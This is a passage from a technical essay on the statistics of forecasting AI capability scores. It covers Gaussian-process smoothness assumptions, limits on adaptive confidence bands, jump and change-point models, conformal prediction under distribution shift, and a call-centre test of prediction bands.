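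$$\nu = \tfrac12:\; e^{-\tau/\ell} \qquad \nu = \tfrac32:\; \left(1 + \tfrac{\sqrt3\,\tau}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt3\,\tau/\ell} \qquad \nu = \tfrac52:\; \left(1 + \tfrac{\sqrt5\,\tau}{\ell} + \tfrac{5\tau^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,\tau/\ell}$$

The case $\nu = 1/2$ is the fading-departures process again, whose curves are continuous but too jagged to have a slope. Curves with $\nu = 3/2$ have a slope, and those with $\nu = 5/2$ also have a curvature. The length-scale $\ell$ sets how long departures last.

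Suppose a curve without noise varies around a known mean with a standard deviation of 10 points and a length-scale of two years. For these three values of $\nu$, the forecaster needs nothing from the past except the height at the cut point and whichever derivatives exist there. The typical forecast errors in points are:

| Smoothness | Three months ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
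| $\nu = 1/2$ | 4.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| $\nu = 3/2$ | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| $\nu = 5/2$ | 0.17 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

The overall variance and the length-scale are the same in every row, so the difference in smoothness alone makes the three-month band nearly 28 times narrower in the last row than in the first.

Smoother processes have narrower bands in this table, but in the earlier one the integrated random walk had the widest band, despite being smoother than the plain random walk. The processes here have the same total variation, while those in the earlier table had the same error one quarter ahead. Near the cut point, the error of a Matérn process grows as $h^\nu$, so it starts smaller for a smoother curve but then rises more steeply. If two processes have the same error one quarter ahead, the smoother one can therefore have a much wider band a year or two later. Saying only that progress is "smooth"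 doesn't determine whether the band should be wide or narrow.

### A short piece that fixes the whole curve

As $\nu \to \infty$, the Matérn correlation approaches $e^{-\tau^2/2\ell^2}$, known as the squared exponential covariance, the Gaussian kernel or the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Curves with this covariance have derivatives of every order, and any noise-free piece of such a curve, however short, determines the rest exactly.

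A series used by Qaqish, Banerjee and Li (2026), in *Sharp Asymptotic Theory of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Processes*, makes the reason visible. With time $t$ measured from the cut point and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the curve, every such curve has the form

$$F(t) = \sigma\,e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}\left(\xi_0 + \xi_1\frac{t}{\ell} + \xi_2\frac{t^2}{\ell^2\sqrt{2!}} + \xi_3\frac{t^3}{\ell^3\sqrt{3!}} + \dots\right)$$

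where the $\xi$'s are independent standard normal numbers. The height of the curve at the cut point gives $\xi_0$, its slope gives $\xi_1$, its curvature then gives $\xi_2$, and so on. A short noise-free piece is enough to calculate all these derivatives, and with them every $\xi$.

Each derivative removes part of the uncertainty about the future. Once the height and the first $m-1$ derivatives are known, the remaining error variance at horizon $h$ is $\sigma^2$ times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean $h^2/\ell^2$ is at least $m$. For the curve in the last table, the typical error two years ahead is 8.0 points if the forecaster knows only the height, 5.1 with the slope as well, 2.8 with the curvature, and 0.24 with the height and five derivatives. Longer horizons require more derivatives, but the probability always falls to zero as $m$ rises, and so does the width of the band.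 Under this assumption, an hour of perfect readings would determine the curve for the next century, because it would determine every derivative.

Real scores contain noise, which hides the higher derivatives. Qaqish and colleagues show that $n$ noisy readings from a fixed interval can recover a number of terms that grows only in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$. That ratio is 3.0 for a hundred readings and 5.3 for a million. Noise therefore keeps the band's width above zero, but the forecaster is still assuming that precise enough measurements would reveal the rest of the curve.

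### Stein's objection and the usual defence

Michael Stein raised this objection in *Interpolation of Spatial Data* (Stein, 1999), a book on kriging. Rasmussen and Williams report that he argued such strong smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family instead. *Estimation and Interpolation in Model-Based Geostatistics* (Zhang, 2004) explains that he recommended it because it has a smoothness parameter, which the popular alternatives lack. Stein was just as critical of modellers who assume by habit that a process has no derivatives, and that criticism would apply to a random walk chosen only for convenience.

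Users of the squared exponential could argue that it does no harm. It is simple and often works, as Karvonen and Oates (2026) concede in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*. They also concede that Stein admitted that a perfectly observed interval rarely occurs in practice. According to *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (2019), its estimates converge at close to the best possible rate if the length-scale suits the smoothness of the true curve. Rasmussen and Williams think it is probably very hard to tell from noisy data whether $\nu$ is 7/2, larger, or infinite.

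That conclusion is often reasonable for filling gaps between observations, but it is risky for forecasting, because processes that look alike over the record can differ greatly after it. Noise does not remove the difference. If noise hides everything except the height and slope at the cut point, the typical error two years ahead is 5.1 points under the squared exponential and 8.2 points under the Matérn process with $\nu = 3/2$.

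To show how far the overconfidence can spread, Karvonen and Oates place noise-free observations on a grid in one corner of a square and compute the model's variance over the rest. The variance rises quickly away from the grid with Matérn covariances, but with the squared exponential it stays essentially zero across a neighbouring region that contains no observations. They argue that re-estimating the length-scale as data arrive does not help, because a shorter length-scale only slows the variance's fall to zero.

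They are also unimpressed by the common practice of adding a tiny artificial noise variance, such as $10^{-8}$, so that a computer can invert the covariance matrix. Real measurement error on an AI index is far larger and does widen the band, so their most extreme pictures overstate the danger for capability curves. Their recommended default, a Matérn covariance with $\nu$ of 3/2 or 5/2, still seems the better choice unless the curve is known to have derivatives of every order.

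### Why no method can learn the smoothness safely

Low (1997) proved in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that, for the usual smoothness classes, no interval can be narrow when the curve is smooth, wide when it is rough, and contain the true value 95% of the time in both cases. A forecaster therefore can't get such a band by letting the data choose the smoothness.

His theorem concerns the height of an unknown probability density at one point, estimated from $n$ independent draws. Suppose an interval has at least 95% coverage for every density whose $k$-th derivative stays within some bound. Then, for large $n$, its average length must be of the order $n^{-k/(2k+1)}$ at every density strictly inside that bound, including infinitely smooth ones. The same holds for a curve observed with noise.

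If a bump added to a very smooth curve is low and narrow enough, $n$ noisy observations can hardly reveal it. The interval has to cover the curve both with and without the bump, and since the data look almost the same in both cases, it has to be about as long as the bump is high.

If the forecaster guarantees coverage for all curves with one bounded derivative, a million observations allow an interval with length of the order of 0.01. If the curve were known to be extremely smooth, the order would be close to 0.001. Ignoring constants, the guarantee makes the interval about ten times longer, even when the curve is that smooth. The data do not supply the bound on the derivative, and *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) stresses that the best intervals depend on smoothness parameters that are unknown in most applications.

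Unknown smoothness is less of a problem for estimation, because some estimators adapt to it and come close to the best possible accuracy for each level. Genovese and Wasserman point out that statisticians can therefore have an estimate that is near the truth but be unable to show from the data that it is. For whole curves, they find that a band with guaranteed coverage over the same range of smoothness does not get narrower as observations accumulate. Cai and Low show in *Adaptive estimation of linear functionals under different performance measures* that, in many settings, an interval centred on an adaptive estimate must also have poor coverage or be needlessly long.

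Low notes one exception, which is that intervals can adapt across certain degrees of roughness if the curve can only rise. In AI, the best score to date can only rise, so this could help locate the trend within the record. After the cut point, however, the constraint gives a lower bound but no upper bound.

Bayesian methods have the same limit. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, study a curve made of infinitely many fixed shapes, ordered from coarse to fine. An analyst observes the amount of each shape, $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, with noise. Under the prior, the amounts are independent and Gaussian, and $\theta_i$ has variance $i^{-1-2\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ means a smoother curve. The analyst picks the $\alpha$ that makes the data most probable, then draws a ball around the estimated curve, meant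 to contain the true curve with, say, 95% probability.

This fails completely for some curves. Szabó and colleagues construct an "inconvenient truth" by setting long runs of the amounts to zero. When the noise hides all detail finer than such a run, the curve appears to have no fine detail, so the analyst picks too large an $\alpha$ and draws too small a ball. Along a sequence of increasing sample sizes, the chance that the ball contains the true curve falls to zero.

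They then give a condition that rules such curves out, which they call a polished tail. From some level $N_0$ onwards,

$$\sum_{i \ge N} \theta_i^2 \;\le\; L_0 \sum_{i=N}^{\rho N} \theta_i^2$$

for fixed constants $L_0$ and $\rho \ge 2$. In words, all the detail finer than level $N$ can amount to no more than a fixed multiple of the detail just beyond $N$, so the part that the analyst can see is a fair guide to the part that noise hides. For curves of this kind, the ball has coverage close to 100% in large samples if the analyst first enlarges it by a sufficient constant factor. That makes it safe but leaves the stated 95% inexact.

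Almost every curve drawn from the prior has a polished tail, so anyone who believes the prior has already accepted the polished-tail condition. That is a fair defence of the method, but the belief must come from outside the data. If the analyst fixes the smoothness in advance, Szabó and colleagues report that a prior rougher than the truth typically gives good coverage, while other choices can give none. The rougher prior does, however, make the estimate less accurate.

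### Why forecasting is harder than filling gaps

These theorems all concern points with observations on every side, or curves observed over their whole length. More data then bring observations closer to the predicted point, and the effect of many errors in the covariance fades. Stein (1988), in *Asymptotically Efficient Prediction of a Random Field with a Misspecified Covariance Function*, studied when predictions from a wrong covariance function eventually become as good as those from the right one. He required the two Gaussian processes to agree on which events are possible, and the observations to get arbitrarily close to the predicted point. A forecaster cannot meet the second requirement, because the target is a year beyond the last observation however many scores the record holds.

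For the random walk in the first table, measured without error, the typical prediction error halfway between two quarterly scores is 0.5 points. Weekly scores would cut it to 0.14 points. If the drift is known, the typical error one year past the cut point is 2 points with either quarterly or weekly scores.

Interpolation and forecasting also depend on different parts of the covariance. Stein (1999) concludes in the chapter *Equivalence of Gaussian Measures and Prediction* that the slow movements of a process matter less and less for interpolation as observations on a grid get closer together. A swing that takes years barely changes between one week's score and the next, so the neighbouring scores already reflect it. A forecast two years ahead depends mainly on those slow swings, and four years of data include very few of them.

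Low's argument about bumps applies with much more force beyond the cut point. Between observations, a bump has to be small to go undetected, but after the last observation it can be as high as the forecaster's assumptions permit. Suppose someone knows a curve perfectly up to today and is certain only that its pace can change by at most 5 points per year each year. The curve may then end up 2.5 points either side of its current tangent line after one year and 10 points after two. More data about the past cannot narrow that range. The biggest change of pace so far sets a minimum for the limit, but past data cannot rule out a bigger change later.

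### Estimated parameters treated as known

Even a forecaster who has chosen the right kind of process has to estimate its parameters, and often puts the estimates into the formulas as if they were the true values. Stein describes this as common practice in kriging, where analysts estimate the covariance from the same data they interpolate and then ignore the uncertainty in that estimate. The resulting bands are too narrow, by a large amount when the record is short.

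Farmer and Lafond work it out exactly for the random walk with drift. A forecaster estimates the drift and the standard deviation $\hat K$ of the yearly shocks from the last $m$ yearly changes. The average squared forecast error $\tau$ years ahead, measured in units of $\hat K^2$, is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

A forecaster who treated both estimates as exact would expect just $\tau$. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from estimating the drift, as before. The fraction in front comes from estimating the standard deviation, because the forecaster relies on $\hat K$, which a run of small shocks makes too small. The errors follow a Student t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

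With $m = 5$, the fraction is 2. The naive 95% band, $\pm1.96\,\hat K\sqrt\tau$, would contain only 85% of outcomes one year ahead, 76% five years ahead and 68% ten years ahead. A correct one-year band is $\pm3.04\,\hat K$, about 55% wider. These figures assume that the random walk is exactly right, so the whole shortfall comes from errors in the estimates. Bands are also too narrow when they are based on how well a model fits the data used to fit it, as several studies cited by Farmer and Lafond found.

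The parameters of a smoother process are even harder to learn. Qaqish and colleagues derive how fast the estimates improve under the squared exponential covariance when the mean is known and more and more readings are taken within a fixed interval. The error in the noise variance shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so going from a hundred readings to a million makes it 100 times smaller. The errors in the variance and length-scale of the curve shrink only as powers of $\log n/\log\log n$. If those rates held exactly, the same increase in readings would cut the error in the variance by about a quarter and the error in the length-scale by somewhat more than half. They also prove that no other estimator has a better rate. An AI forecaster who scores more models from the same few years therefore learns a good deal about measurement noise but very little about the slow variation that sets the width of a long-range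 band.

A forecaster can allow for uncertainty about the parameters by mixing the forecasts from several plausible sets of them, as Robinson suggests for variances. Most of the extra width then comes from the parameters about which the record is least informative, so the amount depends largely on the forecaster's prior opinion.

### Conditions for the stated coverage

A 95% band from a smooth random process contains 95% of outcomes if all of the following hold:

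- The mean function has the right form, including any trend, and the covariance function is right over gaps as long as the forecast horizon.
- The process is Gaussian, or the forecaster takes the band's multiplier from the distribution that the errors really follow.
- The same process continues after the cut point, without a jump or a slope change that its covariance makes practically impossible.
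- The band allows for the uncertainty in every quantity estimated from the record, including the drift, the variances and the length-scale.
- If the forecaster chose the smoothness from the data, the visible part of the curve is a fair guide to the hidden part. A deliberately rougher assumption can replace this condition, but the band will then usually be too wide.
- The band describes the outcome that someone will later check: a noisy score or the smooth curve beneath it, at one date or at all dates together.

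## What a jump does to the predictor and its band

Adding jumps to the random process shows how much of a band's coverage they remove. Let an ability index follow

$$X(t) = m(t) + \sigma W(t) + \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} J_i$$

Here $m(t)$ is the trend without jumps, and $W$ is Brownian motion with variance $t$ after $t$ years. $N(t)$ is the number of jumps up to time $t$, and $J_i$ is the size of the $i$-th jump. Jumps arrive independently at a rate of $r$ a year, so the number in the next $h$ years has a Poisson distribution with mean $rh$.

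This section's example uses $\sigma = 2$, so without jumps the index's deviation from its trend has a standard deviation of 2 points after one year and 3.5 after three. Jumps occur at a rate of 0.25 a year and add 20 points each. ECI records have climbed by about 14 points a year, so a jump of 20 would be nearly a year and a half of progress at once. The rate is invented, and the section on long records of compute and other technologies covers how often real jumps occur.

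### One covariance, two kinds of future

The jumps add $r\,E[J] = 5$ points a year to the average gain and $r\,E[J^2] = 0.25 \times 400 = 100$ to the yearly variance. The calm part adds another 4, so the variance is 104 a year and the standard deviation at one year is 10.2 points. Gains in separate periods are independent, so the values at dates $s$ and $t$ have covariance $104\min(s,t)$.

A Gaussian random walk without jumps, but with 5 points a year of extra drift and a variance of 104 a year, has the same mean and covariance as the process with jumps. The BLUP depends only on these, so for both processes it equals the latest value, plus the trend's gain, plus 5 points a year. The Gaussian band is also the same for both, 20 points either side after one year.

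The index ends the year between 6 and 14 points above the trend 27% of the time under the Gaussian process, but only about 0.13% of the time under the jump process. Outcomes under the jump process are nearly always either close to the trend or about 20 points above it, so they almost never fall near the central forecast of 5 points above the trend.

Unser, Tafti and Sun (2011) show how general this is in *A unified formulation of Gaussian vs. sparse stochastic processes*, where they build processes by passing random noise through a filter. The filter sets the correlations, and the type of noise determines whether the curve wanders, jumps occasionally or makes extreme moves. Fageot, Uhlmann and Unser (2017) prove in *Gaussian and Sparse Processes Are Limits of Generalized Poisson Processes* that Gaussian processes of this kind are limits of processes made of jumps alone, so large jumps and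 Gaussian wandering are two ends of a range. With 100 one-point jumps a year, up or down at random, the yearly variance from jumps would again be 100, but the chart would look like an ordinary random walk.

In the example, jumps make the band unreliable but leave the central forecast optimal. Future gains are independent of the past, so the BLUP is still the conditional mean, and no nonlinear rule has a smaller mean squared error. This no longer holds if scores are noisy, because a nonlinear rule can treat a rise of 20 points as a jump and a rise of 2 as noise, whereas the BLUP gives each score a fixed weight regardless of how surprising it is. In *Kriging Beyond Gaussianity*, Bevilacqua and Araya (2026) construct a process with a Matérn covariance for which nonlinear prediction beats any linear rule by a margin that grows without limit as observations become denser. They also find many non-Gaussian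 processes for which the linear predictor is nearly optimal but its errors aren't normal, so a good central forecast is not evidence that a Gaussian band is accurate.

### Coverage with and without the jumps

Suppose a forecaster has seen only a period without jumps, and has estimated its trend and its standard deviation of 2 points perfectly. The 95% band at one year is 3.9 points either side of the trend. The probability of no jump by then is $e^{-0.25} = 0.78$. The band contains 95% of outcomes if there is no jump and practically none otherwise, so its coverage is $0.95 \times 0.78$, or 74%. At three years the probability of no jump is $e^{-0.75} = 0.47$ and the coverage is 45%.

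A forecaster who knows the true mean and variance draws the Gaussian band instead. At one year, it runs from 15 points below the trend to 25 above. It contains nearly all outcomes without a jump and 99% of those with one jump, but none with two or more, so it covers 97% of outcomes overall. At three years, it covers 96%. Judged by coverage, this band is good, if slightly wide.

This band is also about five times as wide as it needs to be in years without a jump, which are nearly four in five. Someone checking it year by year would see the outcomes in those years fall within a small part of the band and would be tempted to narrow it, which would bring back the 74% band.

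In this example, the same jump process operates before and after the cut point. The calm band fails only because the record used to estimate it happened to contain no jumps.

### How little a calm record proves

Such records are common. At 0.25 jumps a year, the chance of four years without one is $e^{-1} = 0.37$. A jump is no more or less likely in the fifth year because the first four had none.

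If jumps come at rate $r$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-rT}$. This falls below 5% when $r$ is above $-\ln(0.05)/T$, which is very nearly $3/T$. So after $T$ years without a jump, the 95% upper limit on $r$ is about $3/T$ jumps a year. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the same rule to surgery. A complication that has not occurred in $n$ operations may still have a risk of up to $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30.

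After four years without a jump, the upper limit on the jump rate is 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of a jump in the next year would be 53%. The 13 ECI records in the opening forecast span 21 months, so even if there were no jumps in that period, the limit would be 1.7 a year. To be confident that jumps reduce the calm band's one-year coverage by no more than one percentage point, a forecaster would need about 280 years of data without a jump.

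However, using the upper limit as an estimate in a forecast can do harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such deliberately cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends an honest prior distribution for the unknown rate. Suppose a forecaster began the four years with an exponential prior for the rate, with a mean of 0.25 a year. Four years without a jump halve the mean, and the chance of a jump in the next year is then 11%, far below the 53% implied by the upper limit. After so short a record, the answer depends largely on the prior, even among priors meant to carry no information. A prior that is flat in the rate gives 20%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 11%.

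### Noise, a jump or a new slope

A score 20 points above the trend has at least three possible explanations. If it is a measurement error, the next score will be back on the trend. If it is a jump, later scores will stay 20 points above the trend. If progress has become faster by 20 points a quarter, the curve will be 100 points above the old trend in a year. One score is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the predictor's covariance function determines how the score changes the forecast.

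The table applies the four assumptions from the previous section to 17 quarterly scores. The first 16 lie on the old trend, and the last is 20 points above it.

| Assumption | Forecast for one year later, in points above the old trend |
|---|---|
| Straight line, independent noise | 5.9 |
| Known line, departures that fade within a year or so | 7.4 |
| Random walk with drift estimated from the record | 25 |
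| Integrated random walk | 100 |

If the rise was a jump and no other follows, the right answer is 20. The line and the fading departures treat most of the rise as temporary. The random walk treats it as permanent and also raises the estimated drift by 5 points a year, which happens to equal what future jumps will add on average if they continue at 0.25 a year. The integrated random walk, the smoothest of the four, repeats the last gain every quarter, so it treats a jump as a new slope.

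The straight line makes this mistake too, only more slowly. Suppose the forecaster always fits it to the latest 17 scores and the curve stays 20 points higher after the jump. The forecasts are too low at first. After a year of higher scores, the line is still too low at the latest score but also too steep, and the two errors cancel exactly in the one-year forecast. After two years, the line is 7 points a year too steep, and the forecasts are 11 points too high one year ahead and 18 points too high two years ahead.

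A real slope change, unlike a jump, causes a small error at first and a larger one later. Suppose progress speeds up by 5 points a year without any jump. The expected path stays inside the calm band for seven months. The old trend is 20 points too low after four years, as it would be after a 20-point jump, and 40 points too low after eight. Starting each forecast from the latest score removes the error from a past jump, but after a slope change the forecasts remain too low until the estimated drift catches up.

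Saturation instead makes the forecast too high. Suppose a benchmark score follows a logistic curve and is at 50%, rising by 25 percentage points a year. A straight line predicts 100% in two years and an impossible 125% in three, while the true scores will be 88% and 95%. Saturation is the easiest of the three kinds of break to foresee because the maximum score is known, and a forecaster can largely avoid the error by working on the unbounded log-odds scale. Saturation also makes jumps harder to see. A sudden gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%.

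### Repairs that can widen the band before the first jump

The most direct repair is to forecast with the jump model itself. For each possible number of jumps $k$ before the target date, the future value has a normal distribution, and the forecaster weights these by the Poisson probabilities:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-rh}\frac{(rh)^k}{k!}\; \mathcal N\!\left(\text{trend} + 20k,\; 4h\right)$$

If the jump rate and size are correct, the smallest region that contains 95% of outcomes at one year has two pieces. One extends 4.9 points either side of the trend, and the other extends 3.7 points either side of a line 20 points higher. Together they cover 17 points of the scale, compared with 40 for the Gaussian band, and they show that the index will probably stay near the trend but may jump. But the forecaster has to supply the jump rate $r$ and the sizes, because a record without jumps gives only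 an upper limit on the rate and no information about size.

Change-point models spread the same idea over all possible dates of the last break. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, divide a series into segments whose parameters are independent of one another, and track the run length, the time since the current segment began. At each new observation their algorithm does the following:

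1. For every possible run length, it computes how probable the new observation was, given only the data from that run.
2. It multiplies the weight of each run length by this probability and by the chance that the run continues. That run is now one step longer.
3. It multiplies the same weights by the hazard, the chance that a run ends at that step, and adds the results to get the weight of a new run of length zero.
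4. It rescales the weights to sum to one, and predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions for all run lengths.

In the running example, the hazard is about 6% a quarter. Suppose 16 quarterly scores have scattered around their trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the new level after a break is distributed around the old one with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the seventeenth score is 3 points off the trend, the probability that a break has occurred is 18%. At 4 points off it is 86%, and at 20 points off a break is practically certain. The forecast moves to the new level immediately, and the band is wider than before because only one score determines that level. Adams and MacKay saw the same widening in 4,050 magnetic readings from a drilled well, where the predicted variance rose just after each change of rock layer.

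This repair can also widen the band before a jump happens, by an amount that depends on the hazard. Adams and MacKay predict only the next observation. To predict a year ahead, the forecaster must include the 22% chance of a break in between, which widens the 95% band to 24 points either side. With a hazard of 4% a year, the band would reach only 2.5 points either side. Once the chance of a jump before the target date falls below 5%, a 95% band can exclude nearly all the outcomes in which one occurs and still have the stated coverage. A forecaster who worries about a rare jump should therefore state its probability separately.

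Adams and MacKay set the hazard by hand. Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010), in *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, found the results highly sensitive to such settings and learned them from the data instead. They also modelled each segment as a smooth Gaussian process rather than as independent observations, which suits a capability curve better. One of their tests used the Nile's lowest level each year from 622 to 1284. Their most flexible model identified only one change with complete certainty, a change of instrument just after 715, when the Egyptians installed a better gauge. Adding change points improved a model that predicts each value from the preceding ones, but not a Gaussian process fitted directly to time.

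A model cannot learn the hazard from a capability record with one break or none. In a test on the movements of dancing bees, by contrast, the training data contained four changes in 250 video frames, and the model then followed most of the 15 changes in the next 807 frames. These models also assume that a regime ends instantly. *Change Surfaces for Expressive Multidimensional Changepoints and Counterfactual Prediction* (2018) lets one Gaussian process gradually replace another, which would fit better if a new training method spread through the industry over a year.

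Heavy tails look like an easier way to prepare for surprises. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, apply the joint t distribution of the earlier two-date example to whole curves, with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. For given settings the central forecast again stays the same, but after $n$ observations the error variance gets an extra factor

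$$\frac{\nu - 2 + \beta}{\nu - 2 + n}$$

where $\beta$ is the sum of the squared surprises so far, scaled so that it averages $n$ if the assumed covariance is right. A turbulent record makes the factor larger than one, and a calm record makes it smaller.

The second effect leaves the band too narrow when a jump comes. Suppose the forecaster starts with the true variance of 104 a year and $\nu = 5$, so that the first one-year band is 20 points either side. After four typical calm years of quarterly scores, $\beta$ is only about 1.6 and the band has shrunk to 9.9 points, with a coverage of 77%. Weekly scores over the same four years would shrink it to 4.8 points. With quarterly scores, the band widens again to 19 points only after a jump, too late to cover that jump.

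This is because a Student-t process, as Shah and colleagues prove, is the same as a Gaussian process with one unknown scale for the whole curve, so every calm quarter is evidence that all quarters are calm. They report that it handles change points better than a Gaussian process does, and it probably does recover better after one. Rasmussen and Williams had thought the Student-t process "perhaps not as exciting as one might have hoped", and that still seems right for warning of a first jump.

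The framework of Unser and colleagues allows each shock to have its own heavy tail, which avoids the single scale. The most extreme noise they consider has infinite variance, so the mean squared error is also infinite and there is no covariance function from which to compute a BLUP.

### Repairs that work only after a miss

Conformal prediction bases the band on past forecast errors instead of a random-process model. In the simplest version, the band is just wide enough to have contained 95% of those errors, with a small correction for their number. If past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the coverage is at least 95% whatever their distribution. A band as wide as the largest of $n$ past errors contains the next one with probability $n/(n+1)$, so a 95% band requires at least 19 past errors.

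After a jump or a slope change, the errors are no longer exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore let the band react to its own misses. The forecaster aims at a miss rate $\alpha$, but builds the band at time $t$ for an adjusted rate $\alpha_t$, which changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

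Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the adjusted rate and so widens the next band, while each hit narrows it a little. Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of outcomes at all, the share of misses over $T$ forecasts differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

The adaptive rule was tested on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target and $\gamma = 0.005$. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed rule failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive rule's coverage, averaged over 500-day windows, stayed near 90%.

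That guarantee is useful to someone with thousands of trading days of data, but almost useless for forecasting AI progress. With the same $\gamma$ and a 95% band, the bound for 16 quarterly forecasts is 11.9, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to five percentage points would take 3,820 forecasts, or more than 900 years. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the number of forecasts needed but makes the band's width vary more from one forecast to the next.

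A correct average also doesn't protect any particular forecast. Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that no method can guarantee this protection without assumptions about how the process changes. For any finite band, another process could have produced the same data so far and then put the next outcome almost certainly outside the band. Fang's alternative is to keep the average of the true miss probabilities below the target at all times, with high confidence. Since any finite band might be almost certain to miss, the method must first issue enough bands that cannot miss to keep the average below the target. With a 5% target, the first 19 bands must be infinitely wide, so quarterly forecasts would give no information for nearly five years. A jump model avoids the impossibility result by assuming limits on how often jumps occur and how large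 they are.

Long horizons slow adaptation further, because the forecaster learns of a miss only when the target date arrives. A forecaster who issues a one-year forecast every quarter has four outstanding when a jump comes, and all four are likely to miss because any correction comes too late for them. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* that a very large shift in level causes a miss at every step until the band adapts. A rise in volatility is less damaging, since many errors still fall near zero.

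Three recent methods try to restore coverage faster or with narrower bands after a break, though all of them need outcomes from after the break. In the simulations of *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026), ordinary conformal bands recovered slowly after a change point, and adaptive ones regained their coverage mainly by getting wider everywhere. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to errors made under similar conditions, recovered with considerably narrower bands. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute old predictions as new data arrive, so that the stored errors reflect the current forecasting rule. Their bands were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*,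 detect the break by tracking the old band's coverage error, which accumulates steadily after a break. Once the total passes a threshold, the forecaster can declare a change and start again.

Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, come closer to warning of a jump by predicting which of several states the process will be in. They keep a separate adjusted miss rate for each state. The band adapts faster than under Gibbs and Candès's rule if the predicted switch coincides with the real one and the rate stored for the new state is closer to the correct rate. This helps when the process returns to a state it has visited before, but a first jump leads into a state with no stored errors.

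Sometimes the date of a break is announced beforehand. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied nine such breaks in power markets and at a central bank. When Australia's electricity market moved to five-minute settlement in October 2021, a 90% band fixed in advance contained only 51.5% of the next 400 daily outcomes. To correct this, Li discards all errors from before the date and rebuilds the band from those after it. If the $n$ new errors are independent, the expected gap between actual and stated coverage shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and no method given only the date can improve on that rate.

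In simulations with a shift of five standard deviations, the rebuilt band's coverage differed from 90% by an average of 3.5 percentage points at the fiftieth forecast, compared with 5.2 for the best method that wasn't given the date of the shift. When there was no break, discarding the history roughly doubled the error relative to the best other method. In the Australian data, the coverage of every method Li tried was still at least 45 percentage points from the stated level fifty days after the switch.

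For AI, the breaks with known dates are mostly changes in the measuring instrument, such as METR's new task suite. An evaluator can then score old models on the new tasks and join the two series, which is better than starting again. Companies announce model releases, but an announcement does not show whether the model will produce a jump. At the recent pace of ECI records, accumulating fifty forecasts after a break would take about seven years.

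## Tests on curves that repeat: call-centre days and model training runs

Call centres and AI laboratories both produce many curves of the same kind, one for each day at a call centre and one for each model a laboratory trains. Tests on these curves show how well prediction bands work in favourable conditions.

### Sixty-four afternoons at a call centre

Goldberg and colleagues tested their predictor on calls to the retail service of a large American bank. They had call counts for each five-minute interval from 7 AM to 9:05 PM on 164 weekdays between March and October 2003, excluding holidays and some other abnormal days. The first 100 days served only as past curves, and the last 64 were test days. To forecast a Tuesday, for example, they used only the Tuesdays among the preceding 100 days, so each forecast used about 20 curves.

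For each test day, they forecast the period after noon from the average of past days alone, from the calls up to 10 AM, and from the calls up to noon. Each day's root mean square error averaged 19.1 calls per five minutes with past days alone, 16.8 with data up to 10 AM, and 16.2 with data up to noon. With data up to noon, an earlier method by Weinberg, Brown and Stroud averaged 16.6 and one by Shen and Huang averaged 16.1, but both used all 100 preceding days and the previous day's calls.

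Goldberg and colleagues repeated the test on the centre's workload, which is the number of calls that would be in progress at each moment if staff were unlimited. They also ran it on weekend calls, counted every fifteen minutes, using 27 test days and again about 20 past curves for each day.

| Data | Measure | Past days only | Up to 10 AM | Up to noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday calls | Average error | 19.1 | 16.8 | 16.2 |
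| | Coverage of 95% band | 93.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| | Width of band | 79.7 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| Weekday workload | Average error | 16.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| | Coverage of 95% band | 91.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| | Width of band | 62.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Weekend calls | Average error | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| | Coverage of 95% band | 98.2% | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| | Width of band | 40.2 | 39.5 | 31.4 |

Coverage here is pointwise, averaged over each afternoon's intervals and then over the test days. The width of the bands is based on errors in predicting past days. Coverage was very close to 95% on weekday calls. The workload bands were slightly too narrow. The weekend bands were too wide, and using the noon data made them 22% narrower and brought their coverage closer to 95%. Differences of a percentage point or two may be due to chance, because a band that misses in one interval tends to miss in neighbouring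 intervals that afternoon. The number of independent tests is therefore much closer to 64 than to the thousands of intervals.

### An unusual day and the worst day

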